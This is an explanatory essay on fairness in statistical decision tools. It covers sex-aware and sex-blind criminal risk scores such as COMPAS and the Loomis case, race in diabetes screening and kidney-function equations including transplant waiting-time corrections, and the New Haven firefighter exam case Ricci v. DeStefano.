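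Taking sex into account does not always reduce detentions. If the threshold for detention is lowered to 45 percent, the blind court still detains 300 people, because its estimate for medium records is 44 percent. The trait-aware court now detains all 480 men with medium or heavy records and no women. Compared with the blind court, it releases 60 more women but detains 240 more men.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether a score is unfair if it means different things for two groups, since people don't usually draw that conclusion about hiring. The example partly supports him. If the threshold for detention were 60 percent, the estimates that ignore sex would be just as wrong, but no woman would go to jail because of them, so the women's complaint is about the detentions.

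### Can blindness be a taste for discrimination?

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further. They say that a Broward County court that relied only on the sex-blind scores, and so ignored what sex adds to the prediction, would be engaging in taste-based discrimination against women.

The claim makes sense if one looks only at behaviour. Suppose an observer knows everyone's real risk and sees the blind court detain women whose risk is 40 percent. Preventing a crime is worth two units, so detaining such a woman has an expected benefit of 0.8, which is less than the one unit of harm it does. The observer could explain the court's choice by supposing that it counts the harm of detaining a woman as 0.8 at most, as if her freedom mattered less than a man's. The court also gives up 12 units of net benefit by its own reckoning, just as Becker's prejudiced employer gives up profit.

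Becker's broad definition, which covers ignorance as well as dislike, allows this reading. The claim fails under the narrower definition, which requires intent. The blind court has no preference for men, and it would treat them the same way if they were the small, low-risk group. Even an official who is no longer ignorant, because she has seen the Broward figures, may keep the blind score because she believes that the state should never jail anyone on the basis of sex. She accepts the consequences out of principle rather than dislike. Evidence that she would abandon the principle as soon as it hurt men would change this conclusion, but the scores alone do not provide it.

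The broad sense also stretches the term to cover almost every imperfect prediction, because any court that leaves out useful information will overstate somebody's risk. If a court doesn't check whether defendants have jobs, for example, it may detain employed people who are safer than others it releases. The broad sense would count this as a taste against the employed. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that better information is not always worth collecting. Sex is a special case because courts already know it and save nothing by ignoring it.

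Their other description of the problem, an unjustified disparate impact, fits better because it requires no claim about anyone's feelings. But such an impact makes the score illegal only if a statute covers it.

### Wisconsin's scores and the *Loomis* case

Corbett-Davies and Goel give Wisconsin as an example of a state that uses sex-specific risk tools to correct this problem. They cite the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which a man challenged the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing.

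Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned the score when he ruled out probation. The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in prison.

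Loomis argued, among other things, that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, by taking his sex into account. He relied on *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma cited statistics to defend the law, but the Court refused to accept "loose-fitting generalities" about groups as a justification. Wisconsin answered that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a score that ignored sex would be inaccurate for both.

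The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the state. It held that using sex "promotes accuracy that ultimately inures to the benefit of the justice system", including defendants. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on sex. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score, and the court concluded that he gave the score little or no weight.

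Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the guarantee at issue in *Craig v. Boren*, so the court did not decide the main constitutional question, which is whether using sex in a risk score violates that guarantee. The case concerned sentencing, but Corbett-Davies and Goel think similar reasoning arguably applies before trial.

The court also did not establish how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought that the program might treat being male as a risk factor in itself. The state said that it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with a reference group of the same sex. Lightbourne's *Damned Lies & Criminal Sentencing Using Evidence-Based Tools* gives the same description as the state. On that account, the program gives a man and a woman with identical files the same raw score, then ranks each from one to ten among people of their own sex.

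Ranking people this way can make the overstatement worse. Suppose women generally have lower raw scores than men, and a man and a woman both have a raw score of 50. If 65 percent of the men in the reference group score below 50, he falls in the seventh decile and gets a seven. If 85 percent of the women score below 50, she gets a nine, even though she is less likely to reoffend than he is. If Broward County's scores came from such rankings, the rankings could account for part of the two-point gap that Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute to ignoring sex.

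Wisconsin's method is therefore trait-aware, but the court's argument about accuracy doesn't show that the method gave judges accurate estimates for women. A direct correction would be to report, separately for women and men, how often people with a given raw score reoffend. Loomis may have benefited from being ranked against other men, because a man's score looks less alarming among men than among everyone. If COMPAS instead counted being male as a risk factor, it raised his score. The court approved the use of sex without finding out which way COMPAS used it.

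The court did restrict how judges may use any COMPAS score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. They must also receive written warnings, including one that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, but none of the warnings mentions women.

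### Blind tools in the hands of judges who can see

Other tools, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), leave sex out. The PSA helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds crime-predicting judicial tool exhibits gender bias*, it uses nine factors, mainly prior convictions, failures to appear in court and age. Researchers tested it in a two-year randomised trial with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,890 cases. During the trial, Wisconsin's corrections department was using a sex-specific score for offenders.

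In an expert paper for UN Women, Buchman (2025) writes that COMPAS substantially overpredicts women's risk and that the PSA encourages harsher treatment of men. A score that ignores sex should tend to favour men, but a judge who receives one can still see the defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotally that some judges mentally discount women's scores. The decision then violates anti-classification even though the tool satisfies it, and the size of the discount depends on the judge's guess. Harsher treatment of men is also weak evidence of bias until someone compares men and women who pose the same risk.

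*Comparing meters to yards*, a 2024 study of 241,596 young people in ten states, reports that youth justice tools whose developers claim "gender-neutrality" also frequently put girls in a higher risk category than they should. This finding makes it less likely that the Broward pattern is specific to one county or one program.

### If arrests mismeasure crime

The case for using sex assumes that the data record who reoffends, but they usually record who gets arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

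Suppose that the police are less likely to arrest a woman who commits a crime than a man who does the same. Some of the gap in the data would then reflect police leniency. For leniency to explain ProPublica's whole gap, women who reoffended would have to be about 22 percent less likely to be arrested than men who did, since 47.5 is 78 percent of 61.2. In that case, it would be right to ignore sex when scoring defendants, and a court that considered sex would release women who were just as dangerous as the men it detained.

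Blindness has a real advantage when the outcome is biased for or against a group. A trait-aware score includes the bias as if it were a fact about the group, while a blind score spreads the error over everyone with the same record.

Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that some outcomes are more trustworthy than others. For example, arrests for violence match victims' descriptions of offenders fairly well by race, while drug arrests do not. That evidence is not directly about sex. But the *Loomis* opinion quotes the law professor John Monahan's remark that women's much lower rate of violence is a staple of criminology, so a difference in violent crime is probably real. A risk score needs the difference that remains between men and women with the same record, and the size of that difference is less certain.

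The Broward data have other limits. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. ProPublica followed people through their first two years out of custody, but an earlier spell in jail may have made some of them more likely to offend. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise the common practice of using these data to benchmark algorithms without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. The direction of the sex gap is well supported, but courts elsewhere should not apply a two-point discount derived from the Broward data.

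### Whose complaint is stronger?

Starr (2014) argues in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* that, even if the data were perfect, nobody should receive a longer sentence because of the group they belong to. Starr considers the use of sex in sentencing scores almost certainly unconstitutional, because the U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let accurate generalisations about the sexes justify unequal treatment. The models may estimate a group's average well, but they predict an individual's behaviour only modestly better than chance.

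As in hiring, the obvious reply is that a score that ignores sex also relies on group averages. In the example, a woman with a heavy record goes to jail partly because her score also reflects the men who share her record.

Starr can answer that a criminal record, unlike sex, reflects what a person has done, and that the state sends a damaging message when it labels men as dangerous. This answer is stronger for sentencing than for detention before trial. A sentence is partly a punishment for a past act, and people who are equally to blame have a claim to equal punishment whatever their future risk. Detention before trial is not meant to punish, so the court has to justify it by what might happen if the person goes free.

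In the example, each policy gives someone a reasonable grievance. A man with a heavy record can object to the trait-aware score because a woman with an identical file was released. If the blind score is used, a woman with a heavy record can object that more dangerous men were released. Under anti-classification, only the man's complaint counts, because people are considered alike when their files match. Corbett-Davies and Goel side with the woman because they compare defendants by risk.

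A court could reduce the conflict by using sex only to lower scores. Women would get their own estimates, men would keep the blind ones, and nobody who would have been free under the blind score would go to jail. With a bar of 45 percent, this would free the 60 women without jailing the 240 men with medium records. But the men with heavy records would still have their complaint, and the court would knowingly use estimates for men that were too low.

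Better information might make the choice unnecessary. Starr argues that sex and other contested variables add little predictive power, so less discriminatory tools would probably perform as well. Hamilton's finding that sex is a stronger predictor than other common variables counts against this in Broward County. Starr also worries that risk scores of any kind can crowd out other reasons for a sentence. In a small experiment, people read about two defendants, and half of the participants also saw risk scores. Those without scores gave the longer sentence to the defendant who seemed more to blame, while those with scores gave it to the riskier one. Correcting the scores for sex would not prevent this effect.

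### From sex to race

The argument that a court should use sex because it improves predictions seems to apply to race too, as it does in the debate over medical formulas. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest including group membership, "e.g., race and gender", in a model when a past record means different things for different groups.

Including race in a risk score could help Black defendants. Suppose a white man and a Black man have each sold drugs ten times, but the police arrested the white man once and the Black man twice because they watched the Black man's neighbourhood more closely. A score that ignores race treats the Black man as the more serious offender. A score that includes race can be fitted to give each of his arrests less weight, because each one reflects fewer sales.

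That works only if the outcome is measured fairly. If the score predicts future drug arrests, the same policing will make the Black man more likely to be arrested again, and a model that uses race will raise his score. The argument for using race is therefore weakest where policing has been most unequal. Corbett-Davies and Goel trust the arrest data more for violent crime, but even there, a gap in rearrest rates doesn't show that race would improve a score. In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violence, but using race would help only if a difference remained among people with the same record.

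Measurement is thus a good reason to treat race differently from sex in many criminal cases, but it wouldn't justify a permanent ban. Someone who accepts sex-specific scores but rejects race-specific ones, however good the data, needs a reason unrelated to accuracy. One such reason is what Starr calls the "insidious history" of claims that some groups are dangerous. A state that officially raised people's risk scores for being Black would add to that history even if its estimates were correct. But this argument supports anti-classification even when ignoring a trait makes scores less accurate, and a defender of sex-specific scores would have to explain why it doesn't also protect men.

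## Medical formulas with race removed: diabetes and kidney disease

Doctors use formulas to decide whom to test for diabetes and when a patient with failing kidneys can start waiting for a transplant. Some of these formulas use the patient's race. The health policy organisation KFF reports in *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools. Removing race satisfies anti-classification, but the effect on patients depends on the formula. Leaving race out of diabetes screening gives many Asian Americans worse advice, whereas taking it out of the kidney formula helped Black patients get transplants.

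### Two patients and a diabetes test

About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, which can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes. People who find out early can take medication and change what they eat, but a test costs money and may mean time off work. Doctors therefore recommend testing only to people whose risk is high enough. Research suggests that patients typically benefit from testing if their risk is above 1.5 percent.

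In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated this risk using US health survey data from 2011 to 2018 on 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70. Their blind model used age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Their trait-aware model also used race and ethnicity. The blind model underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients, as two hypothetical patients show.

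| | Asian patient, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | White patient, aged 40, BMI 20.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind model's estimate | 1.15% | 1.9% |
| Actual rate among similar patients | nearly 2% | 1.3% |
| Blind model's advice | no test | test |
| Trait-aware model's advice | test | no test |

The race-blind model rates the white patient as higher risk than the Asian patient, when the reverse is true. As with the sex-blind risk scores, the blended estimate is closest to the true rate of the largest group, and most Americans are white.

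The blind model advises nearly 14 percent of all Asian patients against a test they could expect to benefit from, and advises about 9 percent of white patients to have a test whose drawbacks are likely to outweigh its benefits.

Criteria that require equal results would not help these two patients either. With accurate estimates and a bar of 1.5 percent, doctors would test 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients. To test 85 percent of each group, they would need a bar of about 2.5 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients. The Asian patient would again miss the test, and the white patient would be tested unnecessarily. Requiring doctors to miss the same share of diabetics in both groups leads to almost the same two bars.

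Excluding race does less harm when other facts can replace it, as they apparently did in the calculator for urinary tract infections. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) tested this with the same surveys. They gave a race-blind model ten more facts about each person, including waist size, income and whether close relatives had diabetes, but it still misjudged the groups' risks. Race seems to carry information about diabetes that the usual questions don't capture.

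### What the diabetes errors cost

Coots and colleagues then asked how much harm these errors do. They count the cost of a test as one unit and the benefit of detecting diabetes as 70 units. If a patient's risk is p, the test is worth

70 × p − 1.

This is zero when p is 1/70, or about 1.4 percent, close to the recommended threshold. The test is worth 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 units for the Asian patient, whose risk is about 2 percent, and 0.91 − 1 = −0.09 units for the white patient. At the paper's assumed value of $100 per unit, following the blind model's advice costs the Asian patient $40 and the white patient $9.

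| Group | People whose advice changes when the model uses race | Average gain per person in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 16% | $7.77 |
| White | 7% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 4% | $0.05 |
| Black | 3% | $0.04 |

The shares for Asian and white patients differ slightly from those in the other paper, but the pattern is the same. Using race gains only about $1.50 per person across the whole population. The gain is small because, as in hiring, a better estimate changes the decision only for people near the threshold. They are a minority, and for them a test is worth about as much as it costs.

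That average includes some serious losses. Out of 10,000 Asian adults, the blind model wrongly advises about 1,400 against a test. If their risk is around 2 percent, 28 of them have diabetes that a test would have found, while the other 1,372 avoid a test they did not need. The expected loss is small for each of the 1,400 because nobody knows in advance who the 28 are.

Coots and colleagues conclude that the medical benefit of using race may not justify it if there are important reasons against it. For example, using race might reduce patients' trust in doctors or encourage the belief that racial differences in health are innate. Sharad Goel, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2018 paper that criticised anti-classification. He and his colleagues still hold that ignoring race makes predictions worse, but they now add that worse predictions may do little harm.

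The same team made a similar argument about heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine*). They removed race from established formulas for these diseases by averaging each formula's estimates across racial groups. At least 95 percent of people got the same recommendation with or without race in the formula. The paper defines one unit of benefit as the benefit of treating or screening someone who has the disease.

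| Disease | Units gained per 10,000 people by a blind formula, compared with never intervening | Further units gained by using race |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 11 | 0.5 |
| Lung cancer | 158 | 1.8 |

The gains are this small only if doctors set the risk threshold where costs and benefits balance. When care is scarce, the threshold has to be higher, and people just below it miss out on care that would have been worth its cost. If there were only enough diabetes tests for the riskiest half of Americans, the threshold would be about 6 percent. Someone at that threshold who missed a test would lose 70 × 0.06 − 1 = 3.2 units, or $320.

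The heart disease figures show the same effect. If only the riskiest quarter of patients could get cholesterol-lowering statins, using race would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. At the usual risk thresholds, no racial group gained more than 17 units for any of the three diseases.

These calculations also assume that detecting a disease helps everyone equally. In the United States, Black women get breast cancer less often than white women but have a 40 percent higher death rate from it. A formula based only on the chance of getting the disease could therefore underestimate how much Black women would gain from prevention.

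### A kidney formula that multiplied by race

Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure GFR directly, they give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the kidneys remove it. Laboratories usually estimate GFR instead from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A higher creatinine level gives a lower estimate.

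In earlier studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people whose kidneys worked equally well. From 1999, the standard equation therefore raised the estimate for Black patients. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney disease institute, gives the 2009 version. For a woman whose creatinine level c is above 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, it amounts to

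GFR = 141 × (c / 0.7)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018,

multiplied by 1.159 if she is Black.

A 51-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 2.9 gets an estimate of 18.0 if she is not Black and 20.9 (18.0 × 1.159) if she is.

This difference affects when she can get a transplant. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients can start building up waiting time once their GFR falls to about 20. With an estimate of 20.9, the Black woman doesn't qualify. She has to wait until her estimate without the race factor would be 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If her GFR falls by two points a year, she qualifies about 16 months later than a white woman with the same test results.

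The delay added to other disadvantages. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to suffer kidney failure but less likely to get a transplant. The wait for a kidney averages three to five years.

Researchers had attributed the higher creatinine levels to greater muscle mass. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls the theory behind the race factor false and notes that some early studies included few Black patients. The 2009 equation, however, used data from 8,254 people, about 2,600 of them Black, and the difference in creatinine appeared there too. These data support a statistical difference between the groups studied, but they don't explain it or show that it holds for every Black patient.

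### Removing the factor and restoring lost time

A laboratory can take race out of the equation by dropping the 1.159 multiplier, so that Black patients' estimates come from the formula already used for everyone else. Researchers can also fit a new equation to the same data without race, which is how they produced the 2021 equation.

The 2021 equation gives the 51-year-old woman an estimate of 19.0, whatever her race, which is close to the average of her two old estimates, weighted by the 31.5 percent share of Black people in the data. If she is Black, she can now start building up waiting time. If she is white, she still qualifies, but her estimate has risen by a point, so white patients like her now have to be slightly sicker before their estimates fall to 20.

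In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race. The task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for American transplants, then banned formulas that include race. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) dates the ban to 27 July 2022.

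The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes a further policy, in force since 5 January 2023, to correct their waiting times. Hospitals had to search old medical records for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race factor and credit them with the lost time.

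A team led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi compared transplant rates before and after this policy, using national data from January 2022 to June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, and that 7,484 of them got a new kidney during the study. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. HealthDay (2026) calls the study quasi-experimental. The policy was not randomly assigned, so other changes around the same time could account for part of the rise.

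The transplant rate for other candidates didn't change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who took no part in the study, concluded that improving care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races". But the data are also compatible with a small decrease. Donated kidneys are scarce, and Black candidates make up about 30 percent of the list. If all the extra transplants had used kidneys that would otherwise have gone to other candidates, their rate would have fallen by 5.3 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 2.3 per 1,000 listings. A decrease that small could be hard to detect while the overall transplant rate was rising.

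Hospitals corrected 32 percent of Black candidates' listings in the first year, according to a separate analysis described by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some of the others had no lost time to recover because doctors first found their disease when their kidneys failed. Missing records also prevented some corrections. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 received a correction and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results.

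The correction depends on race. According to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, only candidates registered as Black or African American can receive it, because the old formula applied the race factor only to their estimates. Anti-classification forbids this, but applying the rule only to new patients would have left thousands of people behind others whose waiting time had started earlier because of their race.

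OPTN could have written a policy that never mentioned race, such as one telling hospitals to credit anyone whose reported estimate was above 20 under the 2009 equation but is 20 or below under the 2021 equation. Only Black patients meet that condition, because the new equation raises everyone else's estimates. The policy would satisfy the formal rule only in the way that sorting applicants by "Mr" and "Ms" does, because a patient's creatinine level and old estimate together show whether the laboratory had recorded the patient as Black.

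### Accuracy and drug doses

The 2021 equation helped Black patients join the waiting list, but it did not make the estimates more accurate overall. Its developers tested several equations on 4,050 people whose kidney function was measured directly. The table gives the median error in each group. A plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
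|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the race factor | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The typical error for Black participants stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the error for everyone else grew. The difference between the groups' errors rose from 3.2 points to 7.6. Still, for every equation, at least 85 percent of the estimates were within 30 percent of the measured value.

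Even the direction of the 2009 equation's error is uncertain. When the developers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured kidney function, the equation was right on average for Black participants and too low for everyone else. The difference in error between the groups did not change. The claim that the equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function is therefore less certain than the claim that it made them wait longer than white patients with the same creatinine.

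Errors in either direction can harm patients who take drugs that the kidneys remove from the body. Suppose a doctor should halve the dose of a drug when a patient's GFR is below 30. A Black patient with a true GFR of 32 and an estimate of 28 gets half the dose she needs. A white patient with a true GFR of 28 and an estimate of 32 gets the full dose, and the drug may build up to a harmful level. These four-point errors match the medians in the table, but most people in that test had much healthier kidneys, so typical errors near a GFR of 30 may be smaller.

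Even so, in a consensus statement published by the National Kidney Foundation (2026), five US pharmacy organisations support replacing the Cockcroft-Gault formula with the 2021 equation for decisions about medication. Researchers developed the Cockcroft-Gault formula from data on 249 white men. According to the statement, the 2021 equation, once adjusted for the patient's body size, better predicts how fast the kidneys clear four drugs or groups of drugs, including the antibiotic vancomycin. The statement allows exceptions for some continuing trials of drugs whose safe and harmful doses are close together.

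This is weak evidence that removing race improves dosing, because the Cockcroft-Gault formula that pharmacists would be replacing doesn't use race either. The advantages in the statement come mainly from better laboratory methods and more varied data. Researchers don't yet have such a comparison for most drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. The University of Minnesota College of Pharmacy's *Shifting Paradigms in Kidney Function Assessment for Medication Dosing* (2026) warns that following an older drug label can lead to a different dose than using the new equation. Pharmacists then have to use their judgement and sometimes monitor the drug level in the patient's blood.

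### Why the effects differ

Removing race lowers the diabetes model's estimates for Asian patients and the kidney equation's estimates for Black patients. Doctors respond differently to a low estimate in each case.

| Decision | Meaning of a low estimate | Usual result of a low estimate | Effect of removing race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes test | low risk of disease | no test | fewer Asian patients get a test |
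| Transplant list | badly damaged kidneys | waiting time begins | Black patients start waiting sooner |
| Drug dose | badly damaged kidneys | smaller dose or different drug | Black patients get smaller doses |

The same equation can therefore help a Black patient at the transplant clinic and harm her at the pharmacy. A hospital could use race for one decision and leave it out for the other, but two different estimates of the same patient's kidney function would be confusing. The National Kidney Foundation lists consistency among the benefits of a single equation in its statement.

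A small error also matters more for the transplant list than for a diabetes test. Patients at the 1.5 percent threshold for diabetes testing have little to gain or lose from the test. The transplant list has its threshold, a GFR of 20, because kidneys are scarce. Patients at that threshold benefit from starting their waiting time earlier and gain nothing from a delay.

Coots and colleagues expect trait-aware formulas to be especially useful to minority patients when care is scarce, but they have in mind formulas that show a high-risk group to be at high risk. The kidney factor instead made a group with a high rate of kidney failure look less in need of a transplant. Even a perfectly accurate factor could have kept some Black patients off the transplant list longer, because prioritizing patients by kidney function does not address the other obstacles those patients face.

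A defender of the 2021 equation can argue that, for a Black patient who needs a transplant, joining the list a little too early is much less harmful than joining it too late. That is a reasonable argument for accepting some inaccuracy. But it rests on consequences, so it supports this use of a race-blind formula without showing that race should never affect a medical decision.

The two formulas also used race differently. The diabetes model uses it to help predict the disease itself, while the kidney equation used it to correct the interpretation of a blood test. Doctors can replace that correction with a better test, but they can't as easily measure whatever makes diabetes more common among Asian Americans of the same age and BMI.

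One such blood test measures cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter. The review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that including race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. The developers of the 2021 equation also found that a race-blind equation using both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than one using creatinine alone, with smaller differences between the groups. Measuring cystatin C therefore lets doctors leave out race without accepting the errors of the creatinine equation, although many hospitals still can't get the results quickly.

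Diagnoses can mismeasure disease, just as arrests can mismeasure crime. The diabetes surveys included laboratory data, so they didn't depend on doctors' diagnoses, but many medical records do. Suppose two groups are the same size and 2 percent of each has a disease, but doctors detect every case in one group and only half the cases in the other. A trait-aware model would estimate the risks at 2 percent and 1 percent. If the threshold for recommending a test is 1.4 percent, the group whose cases doctors already miss would fall below it. A blind model would estimate 1.5 percent for everyone, so both groups would be recommended for testing. Coots and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that using race can make errors worse when the data have this problem.

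### What medical bodies recommend

American medical bodies have mostly moved towards race-blind formulas. The American Heart Association has released equations for heart disease risk that leave out race. In its June 2026 announcement, the National Kidney Foundation defends race-free kidney estimates partly by arguing that the old approach sorted everybody into two racial categories. That objection would apply even if the race factor were right on average, because people within each category differ greatly.

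Europe has made its kidney estimate race-blind in a different way. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation but does not report separate values for Black people. This approach is more accurate for most Europeans than the 2021 equation, which slightly overestimates their kidney function. It is less accurate for Black patients, with a median error of 7.1 points in the American test, compared with 3.6 for the 2021 equation. The federation also recommends using cystatin C more often.

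Some doctors have also used different cutoffs by race for anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, notes that the World Health Organization and the American professional bodies for paediatricians and obstetricians now advise against this. Some studies found no significant racial difference after adjusting for diet and socioeconomic status. If those studies are right, separate cutoffs could lead doctors to treat the effects of a poor diet as normal for a racial group.

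## The New Haven firefighter exam: ignoring race when the test itself has a disparate impact

An exam score, like a creatinine level, can mean different things in different groups. American law limits what an employer may do about this, because it restricts both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The leading case on how these two restrictions interact is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about a promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut.

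### Who passed and who could be promoted

In late 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The written test counted for 60 percent of the score and the oral test for 40 percent, as the city's contract with the firefighters' union required. The city paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write the exams. The firm interviewed officers and rode along with them to learn what the jobs involved. It deliberately included extra minority firefighters in this research, and put two minority members on each three-person panel for the oral test.

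| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 (58%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (20%) |
| Eligible for the open posts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Took the captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| Eligible for the open posts | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers still on the list, so passing the exam was not enough to get promoted. Only the top ten candidates had a chance at the eight open lieutenant posts, and only the top nine at the seven open captain posts. The highest-ranked Black candidates came 13th on the lieutenant exam and 15th on the captain exam.

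Nine Black candidates passed the exam, although Patty and Penn write that none did. The exam still ruled out every Black candidate for the posts open at the time. The lists were to stay valid for two years, and later vacancies would have allowed the city to consider at least three Black candidates for lieutenant.

The results needed approval from the city's Civil Service Board, which held five public meetings. Federal agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The Black pass rate was 54 percent of the white rate on the lieutenant exam and 59 percent on the captain exam. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the board that he had paid a neighbour to read the study materials onto tape and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day. The board split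 2–2 without approving the results, and the city promoted nobody. Ricci, 16 other white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

### A constant decision that the Court called race-based

The trial judge ruled for the city, partly because "the result was the same for all". Every candidate had taken the same test, and the city had discarded everyone's results. The Supreme Court had upheld the closure of Jackson's swimming pools on similar reasoning.

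This time the Court disagreed, by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white". He called this disparate treatment, even if the city's intentions were good.

Kennedy objected that the board's decision depended on the racial make-up of the whole list, which the formal definitions of anti-classification don't capture. If one firefighter had been of a different race, the board would almost certainly still have thrown out the results, and that firefighter would still not have been promoted. If half of the top scorers had been Black, the board would probably have approved the list. Comparing two candidates with the same score can't reveal this dependence on the list as a whole.

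Kennedy held that an employer may make a decision of this kind only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, prohibits both disparate treatment and unjustified disparate impact. Kennedy's standard falls between the positions of the two sides. The plaintiffs argued that avoiding a disparate impact can never justify disparate treatment, while the city argued that a sincere belief that it was obeying the law should be enough.

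Unequal pass rates alone do not meet this standard, because they are only the first step in a disparate impact case. If the employer shows that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, it wins unless the challengers point to an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

Kennedy found that New Haven had little evidence on either point. The exam's designers had documented their work, and the city never asked for the technical report it was entitled to. The city argued that giving the oral test 70 percent of the weight would have made two Black candidates eligible for the lieutenant posts and one for the captain posts. Kennedy replied that nobody had shown this weighting would identify officers as well as the original one.

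Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent put more weight on the fire department's history. Only one of its 107 officers was Black in the early 1970s, and only one of its 21 captains was in 2003. She criticised the city for taking its exam format from a two-decade-old union contract without asking whether it found the best leaders. Nearby Bridgeport had given more weight to its oral exam, and minority firefighters held a third of its lieutenant and captain posts. A testing expert had also told New Haven's board that practical exercises would better identify good supervisors. But he also called the written test "reasonably good" and suggested that the city might approve the results and change its methods later. He sold competing tests, and the city later hired him.

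Justice Samuel Alito thought a jury could find that fear of a lawsuit was a pretext and that the mayor wanted to please an influential Black pastor. Whatever the motive, the case did not establish how well the scores predicted performance as an officer, for white or Black candidates, so nobody can say whether using the results would have rewarded the best candidates or repeated an older disadvantage.

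### An exam that underrates one group

Patty and Penn warn that satisfying anti-classification can sometimes make discrimination worse. A hypothetical test taken by 100 people from each of two groups illustrates how.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified among those who passed | 48 (80%) | 27 (90%) |
| Failed | 40 | 70 |
| Qualified among those who failed | 8 (20%) | 49 (70%) |
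| Qualified in total | 56 | 76 |

As in earlier examples, a good hire gains the employer one unit and a bad hire loses two, so the employer gains on average by hiring anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of being qualified. A trait-aware employer hires the 60 members of Group A who passed and all 100 members of Group B, since even the Group B members who failed have a 70 percent chance of being qualified.

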